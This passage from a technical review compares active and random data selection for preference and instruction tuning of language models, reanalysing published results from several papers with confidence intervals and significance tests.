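| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.426 ± 0.224 | 0.615 ± 0.070 | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |

In the first row, random choice leads by 18.7 points, and each method's win rate varies by only about a point between seeds. A rough 95% confidence interval for the lead, calculated here from the published means and standard deviations, is 16 to 21 points, so three seeds are enough to detect a difference this large.

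In the second row, active selection leads by 21 points, but the win rates vary by about 20 points between seeds. The same calculation gives an interval from 24 points behind to 66 points ahead, so we can't tell from this row which method is better.

The gap in the third row is only 0.6 points, but its interval runs from about 5 points behind to 6 points ahead for active selection. That covers almost all of the 1 to 6 point gain that Muldrew and colleagues reported, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the methods are equal. Assuming the same spread, Oh and colleagues would have needed about 14 seeds per method to narrow the interval to 2 points either way.

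The full tables favor random choice over active selection. Random choice has the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons and active selection in 10. At the 5% level, random choice is significantly better in nine comparisons and active selection in none, while the other 18 are undecided. These counts are also calculated from the published figures. Nine significant results in the same direction are more than the one or two expected by chance if the methods were equal.

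Random choice also won all six comparisons with GPT-5 judges, by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback, with the full-sized GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B trained with active selection did no better than it had before training. Active selection did somewhat better on benchmark accuracy, leading in 16 of the 27 comparisons, though often by less than a point.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's responses are already informative enough for a random sample to suffice, though they don't test this directly. Their explanation could account for a tie, but not for the rows where active selection clearly did worse than random choice. The wide-margin rule may pick pairs that the model already orders correctly.

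### When the judge changes the result

The choice of judge often affected the win rates more than the selection method did. With random pairs, Qwen3-1.7B's win rate on harmlessness was 0.60 with Beaver, 0.61 with Skywork, 0.85 with GPT-5-mini and 0.98 with DeBERTa. Each figure comes from a separately trained model, graded by the same judge that labelled its training data, so a high win rate may only mean that the judge's criteria were easy to meet. The model with the highest win rate was also the only one of the four to lose much benchmark accuracy, about 5 points.

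Changing the judge can reverse the comparison. On UltraFeedback, with DeBERTa as the judge, random choice beat active selection by 11 to 37 points for all three smaller models. With Skywork as the judge, active selection averaged 3 to 19 points higher for the same models, but the scores varied too much between seeds for any of those leads to be reliable.

### Collapse behind a rising win rate

In one run, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering. Oh and colleagues trained it with Beaver as the judge and checked 16 responses at several points.

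| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205.8 | 0 of 16 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1 of 16 | not reported |
| 200 | 58.6 | 10 of 16 | not reported |
| 300 | 4.0 | 15 of 16 | not reported |
| 500 and later | 0.0 | 16 of 16 | above 0.70 |

By the end of training, the model gave only empty answers, and Beaver preferred these to the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. Beaver probably gives unreliable scores to responses so unlike its training data. Oh and colleagues describe Beaver as a safety judge, which would suggest that it preferred empty answers because they are harmless. But the version they list, beaver-7b-v1.0-reward, is the one that *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses to score helpfulness, with a separate "cost" model for harmlessness, and an empty answer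 is hardly helpful.

Training with DeBERTa caused a different kind of failure, in which a Llama-3.2-3B model replied to a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

Oh and colleagues say that active selection may help by preventing such collapses. On harmlessness prompts, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy with random pairs under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa, but almost nothing with active selection. The losses with random pairs were uneven across runs. The Beaver result, −9.55 ± 15.90, would result if two runs lost almost nothing and the third lost 28 points.

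If the other results with similarly large losses and spreads also came from one bad run in three, six random runs and three active runs collapsed in the whole study. On harmlessness, all three collapses happened with random pairs. That could easily be luck, since three collapses scattered by chance over the 72 harmlessness runs would all fall on random-pair runs about 12% of the time. On UltraFeedback, each method had three collapses, and Llama-3.2-3B under DeBERTa collapsed with active selection but not with random pairs. The abstract's conclusion that active selection does not prevent collapse significantly better than random choice fits the tables better than the suggestion of a protective effect.

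The benchmarks may also have missed some collapses. They are multiple-choice tests, normally scored by which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that has learned to write nothing could still score well. Oh and colleagues don't say which selection method they used in the run where the model ended up writing nothing. Reporting the share of empty or off-topic answers for every run would show whether active selection protects against such collapses.

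### What defenders of active selection can reply

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters trained with LoRA. They acknowledge that other rules might work better and that much larger models might behave differently. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several alternatives, including a Bayesian method that combines uncertainty with a preference for varied prompts.

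The number of labels is probably a more important limit. Oh and colleagues' settings imply about 10,000 labels per run (625 updates of 64 pairs, with each pair apparently used four times). Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768, and the advantage on movie reviews had already shrunk by then. A method can be useful for the first few hundred labels and make no difference after 10,000. Oh and colleagues report only final scores, which are weak evidence about that early stage.

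Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) worked with small budgets in *ActiveDPO*, labeling only 50 pairs per round from a pool of 3,000. They don't choose wide margins. For each pair, they compute the difference $\varphi$ between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards, and select the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{\varphi^{\top} V^{-1} \varphi},$$

where $V$ sums up the gradient differences of the pairs selected so far. The score is high when a pair would change the model in a direction that earlier pairs have hardly covered. Lin and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length first, because otherwise the rule tends to pick short responses.

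This rule gave higher average rewards than random choice with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, on Reddit summaries and long-form question answering. Muldrew and colleagues' method did well on Gemma but did worse than random choice on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that wide margins reveal mistakes early in training, when the model's preferences are still unreliable, but later mostly mark pairs the model already ranks correctly. That fits the gradient weights above, and it could explain why Oh and colleagues found no benefit in longer runs.

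Lin and colleagues also argue that human labels usually cost far more than the computation needed to choose which pairs to label. This is a fair answer to the roughly 20-fold time overhead that Oh and colleagues measured, at least when people do the labeling. But Lin and colleagues' evidence is limited, because the same reward model labeled the pairs and graded the results, and the grading used only 100 test prompts per task. They also note that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models.

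Tests with known correct answers avoid the problem of a shared judge. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on math and physics questions over four rounds of 300 labels each. On the physics set, WebInstruct, Qwen3-4B reached 44.1% accuracy with random choice and 52.5% with a rule combining entropy and preference uncertainty. On the grade-school math set GSM8K, it reached 93.6% with random choice and 94.6% with the combined rule.

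Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters less for stronger models. Room for improvement seems a better explanation, since Qwen3-4B started at 88% on GSM8K but only 36% on WebInstruct. But on MATH, a harder math set where it started at 69%, the combined rule finished slightly behind random choice. The table has no error bars. Xu and colleagues credit the rules to Muldrew and colleagues, but the experiment isn't a replication, because Xu and colleagues describe choosing pairs on which the model has low confidence, while the original rule chooses pairs on which it has high confidence.

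The largest gains come from a setting with much more varied responses to choose from. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 models answer each prompt and compared rules for picking which two answers to label. A reward model, updated as the labels came in, estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. The table shows improvements over the starting model, Tülu 3 8B, after DPO on the resulting pairs. The last column is for reward models trained on the same pairs and tested on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench.

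| Pair chosen for labeling | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.077 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.020 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two probably strong answers (DTS) | +0.037 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One probably strong, one probably weak (DRTS) | +0.259 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.281 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

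Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the benchmark average and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. By that standard, the two established active rules in the table did worse than random choice for DPO, while the two rules that select pairs with a large quality gap did much better. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the gap rules gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs.

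This shows that active selection can work, but it isn't a test of online DPO. Answers from 30 different models vary far more in quality than several answers from one model, so a good selection rule can improve more on random choice. Producing them all also takes a lot of computation, and Melikidze and colleagues claim savings in labels rather than in total computation.

Even in this setting, a rule that needs no labels did slightly better for DPO. It always pairs an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It raised the benchmark average by 0.137 but the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.100, far less than random choice did. The case for active selection is therefore stronger when the same labels are also used to train a reward model.

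## Instruction-tuning selectors that failed to beat random subsets

Random subsets have also held up well against selectors for instruction tuning, where there are more retests and they go back further. In 2024, two groups retested a total of nine instruction-tuning selectors, with each group using the same training conditions for all the selectors it tested. None of the nine beat random choice consistently across benchmarks, although one did on AlpacaEval. These results show how well reported gains hold up when the dataset, subset size or benchmark changes. They don't directly refute the preference methods, because instruction data has no rejected responses and therefore no margins.

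The claim that a few thousand good examples are enough goes back to 2023. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, and crowd workers tended to prefer its answers to those of the same model trained on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 machine-written examples. However, the 1,000 examples came mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote others themselves, so the study compared two different datasets rather than a subset with its pool. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) did select from a pool, using ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca example from 0 to 5 and keeping the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. In a human study with 160 prompts, the 13-billion-parameter AlpaGasus model won 63 comparisons against the model trained on all of Alpaca and lost 33. GPT-4 also preferred the AlpaGasus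 model to one trained on 9,000 random examples. Many other selectors followed, most tested on similar datasets.

### Six selectors on much larger pools

Developers often fine-tune on hundreds of thousands of examples from many sources. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether selectors still work on such data, and in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* they tried six of them on two large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, including math, programming and general chat. WildChat has about 440,000 English conversations between ChatGPT and its users. The six selectors keep different things:

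- LESS keeps examples whose gradients resemble those of a target set.
- IFD keeps examples in which the question does little to help the model predict the answer.
- SelectIT has the model rate each example and favors high ratings given with confidence.
- Cross-entropy keeps the examples that the model finds hardest to predict.
- DiverseEvol keeps adding the examples least like those already chosen.
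- ZIP builds a subset that compresses poorly, which means that it contains little repetition.

Each selector chose 10,000 examples, and Xia and colleagues also drew five random subsets of that size. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on each subset for three epochs. The table shows the average of six scores covering reasoning (BBH), math (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval), knowledge (MMLU) and following checkable instructions such as a word limit (IFEval, scored strictly and loosely). The random averages are calculated from the published scores.

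| Training data | Llama, OpenHermes | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, OpenHermes | Qwen, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.2 | 43.2 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Random, average of five | 53.0 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 59.2 |
| Random, worst to best | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
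| Cross-entropy | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Full pool | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Xia and colleagues write that most selectors landed within the range of the random draws, but only nine of the 24 results in the table did. Five were above the best draw and ten were below the worst. A selector no different from random choice would beat all five draws one time in six and lose to all five just as often, so chance alone would put about four results at each end. The five wins are close to that number, but the ten losses are well above it.

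The paper's subtitle, "Random Selection is Almost All You Need", goes too far in one respect, because training on the full pool beat the average random subset of 10,000 examples in all four settings, by 1.2 to 4.2 points. On GSM8K, Llama scored 73% after training on the full OpenHermes pool and averaged 57% after training on the random subsets. Random choice was still a good way to pick 10,000 examples.

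### What a test against five random draws can detect

Xia and colleagues compared each selector with the random draws using a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which ranks two groups of numbers together and checks whether one tends to rank higher. The p-values ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, so no selector was significantly better than random. The researchers concluded that no selector beat random choice, but the test was far too weak to support that.

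The paper doesn't state exactly which numbers were ranked. However, its p-values for Llama on OpenHermes match a test that compares a selector's six scores and their average with the same seven figures from all five random draws. (This check and the other calculations in this subsection are not in the paper.) Such a test ranks scores from different benchmarks together. An MMLU score of about 63 outranks an IFEval score of about 43 however the data was selected, and these large differences between benchmarks obscure the small differences due to selection. To reach a p-value below 0.05, a selector would have to beat the random average by about 6.5 points on every benchmark. Even training on all of OpenHermes, which raised Llama's average by 4.2 points, would give a p-value of about 0.12.

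Ranking only the overall averages would avoid this problem, but Xia and colleagues trained one model per selector. When one result is ranked against five random draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, however large the selector's lead. A second run of each selector could have produced a significant result, because two results that both beat all five draws give a p-value of 1/21, just below 0.05.

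If scores are normally distributed and a selector's score varies between runs as much as the random draws do, a single run must beat the random average by 1.1 to 2.2 points, depending on the model and pool, to be significant at the 5% level. Two of the 24 results pass, both for Qwen on WildChat (cross-entropy and ZIP), and chance alone would produce about one. Nine results are worse than random by at least the same margin. Xia and colleagues were therefore right that none of these selectors is reliably better than random selection, and they could have added that several lowered scores. But a gain of about a point would be hard to detect in this experiment.

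Qwen shows signs of such a gain. On WildChat, cross-entropy, DiverseEvol and ZIP beat all five random draws at 10,000 examples and again when Xia and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000, scoring 0.5 to 1.6 points above the random average. DiverseEvol also beat every draw at both sizes on OpenHermes. The larger subsets probably share many examples with the smaller ones, so the results at the two sizes are not fully independent. With Llama on WildChat, DiverseEvol did worse than every random draw at both sizes, and ZIP beat every draw at 10,000 but scored just below the worst at 50,000.

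The 50,000-example results almost certainly contain a copying mistake. For Llama on WildChat, the rows for LESS, IFD and SelectIT are identical to the 10,000-example rows to two decimal places.

### Four selectors across datasets, sizes and benchmarks

Xia and colleagues left out selectors that need a stronger outside model, because scoring a million examples that way costs too much. Diddee and Ippolito (2024) included them in *Chasing Random* and used the smaller datasets where researchers had developed many of the selectors. They tested the AlpaGasus method, Cherry, Longest and DEITA. Cherry uses the IFD score, Longest takes the examples with the longest responses, and DEITA combines a quality score with a check that each new example differs from those already chosen.

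They applied all four selectors to Alpaca, Dolly (15,000 examples written by Databricks employees), Evol (196,000 examples that ChatGPT made by modifying simpler ones) and an 88,000-example sample of FLAN, a collection of over 1,800 language tasks. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from each dataset and trained LLaMA-7B on them, which made more than 60 configurations including the baselines. They tested the models on AlpacaEval, IFEval, a set of multiple-choice tests, and LLMBar, which measures whether a model can tell which response follows an instruction more faithfully.

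The random baseline used three seeds. Diddee and Ippolito redrew a random subset if more than 30% of it overlapped with a selector's choices, so that the baseline would not benefit from those choices by chance. This probably made little difference on the larger datasets. A subset of 10,000 examples is 19% of Alpaca and a smaller share of Evol and FLAN, so a random one would almost never reach 30% overlap with any one selector. Diddee and Ippolito also built a "strict random" baseline, drawn only from examples that no selector had chosen.

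On AlpacaEval, a judge directly compared models trained on selected data with models trained on random subsets of the same size. Only DEITA consistently beat the random subsets. The other selectors' results depended on the dataset and the number of examples. On Dolly, Cherry was the best of the four selectors at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so anyone who chose a selector from the 5,000-example results would have used the worst one at 10,000.

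This reversal may be largely noise, because the selectors and the random baseline supplied mostly the same training data. Any two subsets of 10,000 drawn from Dolly's 15,000 examples must share at least 5,000, and a random subset will share about 6,700 with a selected one. Diddee and Ippolito also used only 300 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts to save money, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of up to about 3 points.

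Changing the benchmark changed the ranking too. Random subsets came last on MMLU alone but were competitive on the average of several multiple-choice tests. Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval, both popular measures of instruction following, were weakly correlated at 1,000 examples and almost negatively correlated at 10,000. On LLMBar, the model trained on the full dataset did best, but the scores in the charts were about 30% or lower. Guessing between two responses should give 50%, so many of the models' answers were probably unusable, which makes this benchmark weak evidence about selection.

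Some of the MMLU differences are also very small. In a check at 1,000 examples, twelve combinations of dataset and selector all scored between 34.3% and 35.4% under the final training settings. Halving the learning rate changed some of these scores by as much as 0.7 points.

Diddee and Ippolito used MMLU scores to check that they had reproduced the selectors properly, but their comparison for AlpaGasus is flawed. They list 36.93 as its published score and 35.2 as their own. In Chen and colleagues' table, however, 36.93 is the score of the random baseline, and AlpaGasus scored 38.78, so the gap is 3.6 points, not 1.7. The published model was also trained on 9,000 examples and theirs on 1,000, so the comparison can't show whether they reproduced the method faithfully.

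Strict random subsets did worse than everything else in most tests, so the examples that selectors choose do seem to have value. In the published version, Diddee and Ippolito (2025) add that gains on IFEval were clearer at 10,000 examples than at smaller sizes. But they mainly object that the gains are too inconsistent to justify the expense, since scoring a dataset can cost more than training on all of it.

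### Why random subsets do well

A random subset keeps roughly the same mix of material as its pool. If 2% of a pool is chemistry, a random sample of 10,000 examples will almost always include 170 to 230 on chemistry. A selector that ranks every example by one score may drop chemistry entirely. This matters more in a pool with 16 sources than in a pool with one.

Xia and colleagues tested this by sorting OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and picking the highest-scoring ones from each cluster. Cross-entropy gained 4.9 points with Llama and 3.2 with Qwen. IFD gained 2.4 with Llama but lost half a point with Qwen, and LESS and SelectIT changed by less than a point. All eight clustered results were still below the random average. Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, that picking from every cluster undid much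 of the harm caused by the worst selectors without making them better than random selection.

*Rethinking Data Selection*, a later paper with a similar title, tested other tasks and found that selecting difficult examples always did worse than random choice on tasks where the model writes free text. It attributed this to poorer coverage. Choosing representative examples from clusters matched or beat random choice.

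Selection scores also tend to measure length or style without anyone intending it. The IFD score of a question $Q$ with answer $A$ is

$$\text{IFD}(Q,A) = \frac{s(A \mid Q)}{s(A)},$$

where $s(A \mid Q)$ is the model's average loss per token on the answer when it sees the question, and $s(A)$ is the loss without the question. A score near 1 means that the question hardly helps, which is supposed to mark an instruction that the model has yet to learn. But Xia and colleagues found that short texts tend to get inflated scores. On OpenHermes, the instructions that IFD chose averaged only 42 tokens. Cross-entropy has the opposite bias, because it adds up the loss over all tokens and so favors long responses, often to simple instructions.

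These biases showed up in the scores for individual skills. After training on the cross-entropy subset of OpenHermes, Qwen scored 55% on GSM8K, compared with 72% before any fine-tuning and at least 81% with each random subset. IFD gave Qwen a better coding score than any random subset (68% against at most 64%) but cut its MMLU score from about 68% to 57%. Testing only on coding would have made IFD look successful. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes a similar split on a smaller dataset, where IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it on BBH.

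Selecting longer examples can help when the selection also preserves coverage. Xia and colleagues took the longest examples from each cluster, and Llama scored 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, 2 to 3 points above the random average. Both gains are large enough to stand out from the random draws. Qwen gained nothing (58.2 and 58.6). Xia and colleagues thought of this rule after seeing the main results, so it deserves a fresh test. In the final version of the paper, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) predicted that the advantage would fade as newer base models are pretrained on more long text.

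A third explanation is that a selector can suit the dataset it was designed on. Alpaca contains many wrong or irrelevant answers, so a filter for accuracy has plenty to remove, and the same filter should help less on a dataset with cleaner answers. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) shows that random subsets of up to 15% of Alpaca always gave worse models than the full dataset, while subsets chosen by its own selector gave better ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Diddee and Ippolito included Alpaca and still found no consistent advantage for the AlpaGasus method.

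### What the selectors' developers could reply

The case that the retest was unfair is strongest for LESS, which selects examples that resemble a target task, such as answering questions in a particular format. In the retest, Xia and colleagues wanted a general-purpose model, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target. LESS was then in effect selecting examples that resembled the pool, which a random subset already does. Selection has a better record with a real target. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), selecting for a target dataset lowered the test loss more than random choice did, with a small improvement even when the target and the pool came from the same source. Diddee and Ippolito themselves suggest concentrating on selection for known targets.

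Xia and colleagues also tested modified versions of DiverseEvol and SelectIT, so their results may understate how well the original methods work. DiverseEvol normally adds one example at a time and measures its distance from everything chosen so far, which would have needed over a terabyte of memory on OpenHermes. Xia and colleagues instead chose each round's examples all at once, so near-duplicates could enter together, and they acknowledge that this may have weakened the method slightly. SelectIT normally combines ratings from models of several sizes, but for Llama they used only one. Still, a selector that needs major changes before it can run on a million examples has a practical limitation, even if its principle is sound.

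Another defense of selectors is that they should help most when the subset is small, because each example matters more. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* supports this for targeted selection, where gradient-based methods often did best on average with small subsets but lost their advantage with larger ones. The evidence is weaker for general-purpose selection, since Diddee and Ippolito found that even at 1,000 examples, DEITA was the only consistent winner on AlpacaEval.

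The choice of benchmark may matter most. AlpaGasus and LIMA became known for results based on human and GPT-4 judgments of open-ended answers, while Xia and colleagues used only tests with checkable answers. Even in the original AlpaGasus results, the advantage over random subsets on such tests was small, ranging from 0.2 to 1.9 points across four benchmarks and two model sizes. On HumanEval, it was one extra problem out of 164 at each size. The retest by Xia and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict the claim that selection improves how answers read. DEITA's consistent wins on AlpacaEval, which is also judge-based, are some evidence for that claim, although the other three selectors showed no consistent advantage there.

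Disagreements like these are hard to settle from published results because selection papers use such different experimental settings, as Liu, Ke and colleagues note in their review *Take the essence and discard the dross*. Papers also continue to test new selectors on the old datasets. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, for example, reports large gains over training on all of Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4.

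*LASER* (2025) does more to address the brittleness of earlier selectors, for which it cites Diddee and Ippolito. It sorts instructions into seven categories and scores each category by criteria suited to it, which protects coverage. It outperformed the baselines in almost all settings, across several model families and subset sizes, but showed no significant gain on a pool heavily skewed towards two of the categories.

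In a narrower setting, *Random Selection Reveals Implicit Knowledge Consensus in Code Generation* compared ways of choosing among several correct solutions to the same programming problem. Rules based on diversity or difficulty had no consistent advantage over picking at random. All the candidates were correct, so a quality filter had nothing to remove.

The 2024 retests also selected at most 50,000 examples, while developers often use several times as many. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested larger subsets and found that many selectors again did worse than random selection, though one simple method still beat it.

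## Selectors that kept an advantage in larger retests

RDS+ was the simple method that still beat random selection in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. It compares the representation of every candidate with those of a few examples from the tasks the finished model is meant for, and keeps the closest matches. Ivison and colleagues tested it on subsets of up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million, and its average score was always higher than that of random selection. Other groups have since confirmed part of this advantage, but it depends heavily on the pool, and a few benchmarks account for most of it.

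### How RDS+ picks examples

The user supplies a query set, a small number of questions and answers like those in the target task. For the math benchmark GSM8K, Ivison and colleagues used only eight. The method then has four steps:

1. Run every candidate and every query example, prompt and response together, through a language model (here Llama 2 7B). At each token, the model's last layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point.
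2. Average the hidden states of each example into a single list, giving later tokens more weight.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each candidate and each query example. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
4. Let the query examples take turns. Each one takes the most similar candidate still available, until the subset is full.

For an example with $L$ tokens and hidden states $h_i$, the weighted average is

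$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}.$$

In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because the model processes text from left to right, so only the later hidden states reflect most of the text.

To build one dataset for several tasks, RDS+ also selects candidates for each task in turn, scoring each candidate by its highest similarity to any of that task's query examples. When Ivison and colleagues instead averaged each candidate's scores across tasks, RDS+ lost 3 points and finished only 0.4 points above a random baseline. Similarities to GSM8K tend to be higher than similarities to AlpacaEval, so averaging probably favors math examples.

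The weighted average in RDS+ was chosen by testing alternatives on the same benchmarks used to compare RDS+ with rival methods, which gave it a small advantage. But an unweighted average scored only 0.6 points lower, and using the last token alone scored 1.0 points lower. Either version would still have beaten every rival in that setting.

### Larger pools help some selectors and hurt others

Ivison and colleagues built their pools from the public datasets behind Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, two families of open instruction-tuned models, but left out the sampling that the models' developers had used to balance the datasets. Because about 71% of the 5.8 million examples in the Tülu 2 pool come from a single source, the researchers used two random baselines, one drawn from the whole pool and a "balanced" one drawn equally from each source.

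In the first experiment, they selected 10,000 examples for one task at a time, trained Llama 2 7B on them, and tested it on that task. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, HumanEval, the original AlpacaEval, TyDiQA (questions in several languages) and SQuAD (reading comprehension). The table shows average scores when they selected from a 200,000-example sample of the pool and from the whole pool. GTR and NV-Embed work like RDS+ but use ready-made text-embedding models. The perplexity rules keep either the examples that the model predicts least well or those in the middle of the perplexity range.

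| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | −0.2 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | −1.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | −3.8 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | −0.5 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | −2.9 |
| NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 | −1.1 |
| GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | +4.3 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | +4.1 |

IFD and both perplexity rules did worse than either random baseline at both pool sizes. Four of the six selectors run on both pools did worse with the larger one, although NV-Embed's drop was no bigger than that of balanced random selection and may not be meaningful. LESS needs gradients for every candidate, which would have taken too much compute for the full pool.

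Selecting from a larger pool probably yields examples that are more extreme on whatever the score measures. Choosing 10,000 examples out of 200,000 keeps the top 5%, while choosing them out of 5.8 million keeps the top 0.2%. A score that favors garbled or odd text then yields more extreme cases of it, while one that measures similarity to the target task yields closer matches. RDS+ scored 20.9 on GSM8K with the small pool and 33.9 with the large one.

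RDS+ beat the next-best method by 2.2 points on the small pool and 4.1 on the large one, and it beat balanced random selection by 4.2 and 9.4. Part of the 9.4-point lead comes from knowing the task, since RDS+ had query examples and the random baselines did not. GTR, which used the same query examples, beat balanced random selection by 5.3 points. AlpacaEval and GSM8K accounted for almost two thirds of RDS+'s lead over balanced random selection. Each selector's score comes from one run per task, while the random scores are averages of three.

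### One dataset for seven tasks

Developers usually want one model that can do many things, so Ivison and colleagues also selected a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 48.0 for GTR, 47.5 for balanced random selection and 44.5 for plain random selection. Every selector except RDS+ and GTR did worse than balanced random selection. RDS+ also beat the Tülu 2 developers' own mixture of the same size, which scored 49.5.

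Drawing equally from each source closed almost half of the gap between plain random selection and RDS+, without scoring any examples. More than half of RDS+'s remaining 3.4-point lead came from GSM8K, where it scored 35.2 against 21.8 for the equal draw. Over the other six tasks, RDS+ led by an average of 1.7 points, though it was slightly behind on MMLU and BBH.

Training on 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+ worked about as well as training on the whole pool, and RDS+ subsets of more than a million examples worked better than the whole pool. RDS+ outperformed balanced random selection at every size from 10,000 to 2.5 million examples. Each size was run only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead at so many sizes.

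The lead was smaller on the Tülu 3 pool of 4.8 million examples. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76.1 across seven tasks after training on 939,000 examples chosen by RDS+, and 74.7 after training on a balanced random subset. About three quarters of that difference came from AlpacaEval, and the lead on the other six tasks averaged less than half a point. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may come from longer answers, because the original AlpacaEval doesn't correct for answer length and *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* found that RDS+ picks longer examples than LESS does.

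### Tests by other groups

Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, reused Ivison and colleagues' code to select 10,000 examples from 200,000. They ran three seeds and tested on all the tasks except AlpacaEval. The last column is calculated from their published scores and leaves out SQuAD.

| Model | RDS+ minus random, six tasks | RDS+ minus random, without SQuAD |
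|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +4.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.3 | −0.7 |

For Llama 2 7B, the scores Ivison and colleagues published show a lead of 2.5 points on the same six tasks, so the rerun confirmed most of the original gain. The results for the Qwen models are less encouraging. On the smaller Qwen model, RDS+ raised the SQuAD score from 16.5 to 46.0 but lowered the average score on the other tasks. SQuAD compares each answer word by word with a short reference, which penalizes correct but wordy answers, so RDS+ may mainly have taught this model to answer briefly.

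In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested RDS+ on the 2 million examples used to fine-tune the 16-billion-parameter Ling-mini-2.0, a pool that the model's developers had already balanced. Over four benchmarks and five runs, RDS+ and random selection nearly tied with 70,000 examples (82.60 against 82.58), and RDS+ was slightly behind with 100,000 (82.28 against 82.55). The two methods also nearly tied when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 40,000 examples from the curated Tülu 3 mixture (67.65 against 67.64). Picking the longest responses beat both by 6 points on the Tülu 3 mixture but scored 8 points below random selection on the Ling pool.

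These ties make sense if much of RDS+'s advantage comes from correcting an imbalance in the data pool. Both groups were proposing rival methods and had little reason to tune RDS+ well, but it has few settings to get wrong.

Shu and colleagues report that their best method, using 70,000 examples, beat training on the full Ling pool by 0.7 points, but they ran it with two settings and kept the better score for each benchmark. With the better single setting used throughout, the method averages 83.27, which is practically the same as the full pool's 83.25 but still 0.7 points above random selection. Nikdan and colleagues' method uses gradients to estimate how much each candidate example would lower the loss on the target task. It beat RDS+ on three of the four models they tested.

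### Separating the similarity measure from the selection rule

A targeted selector combines a representation, which determines how similar two examples appear, with an algorithm that uses those similarities to choose a subset. *A Critical Look* (Nayak et al.) notes that papers often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell where a gain comes from. It compares three representations (RDS+, GTR and the gradients used by LESS) with the turn-taking algorithm fixed, then five algorithms with the LESS gradients fixed.

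In the retest, Llama 2 7B was trained with three seeds on between 500 and 10,000 examples selected from a 200,000-example sample of the Tülu 2 pool. The targets were BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The experiments were repeated on four newer models and on a second pool, Dolci Instruct.

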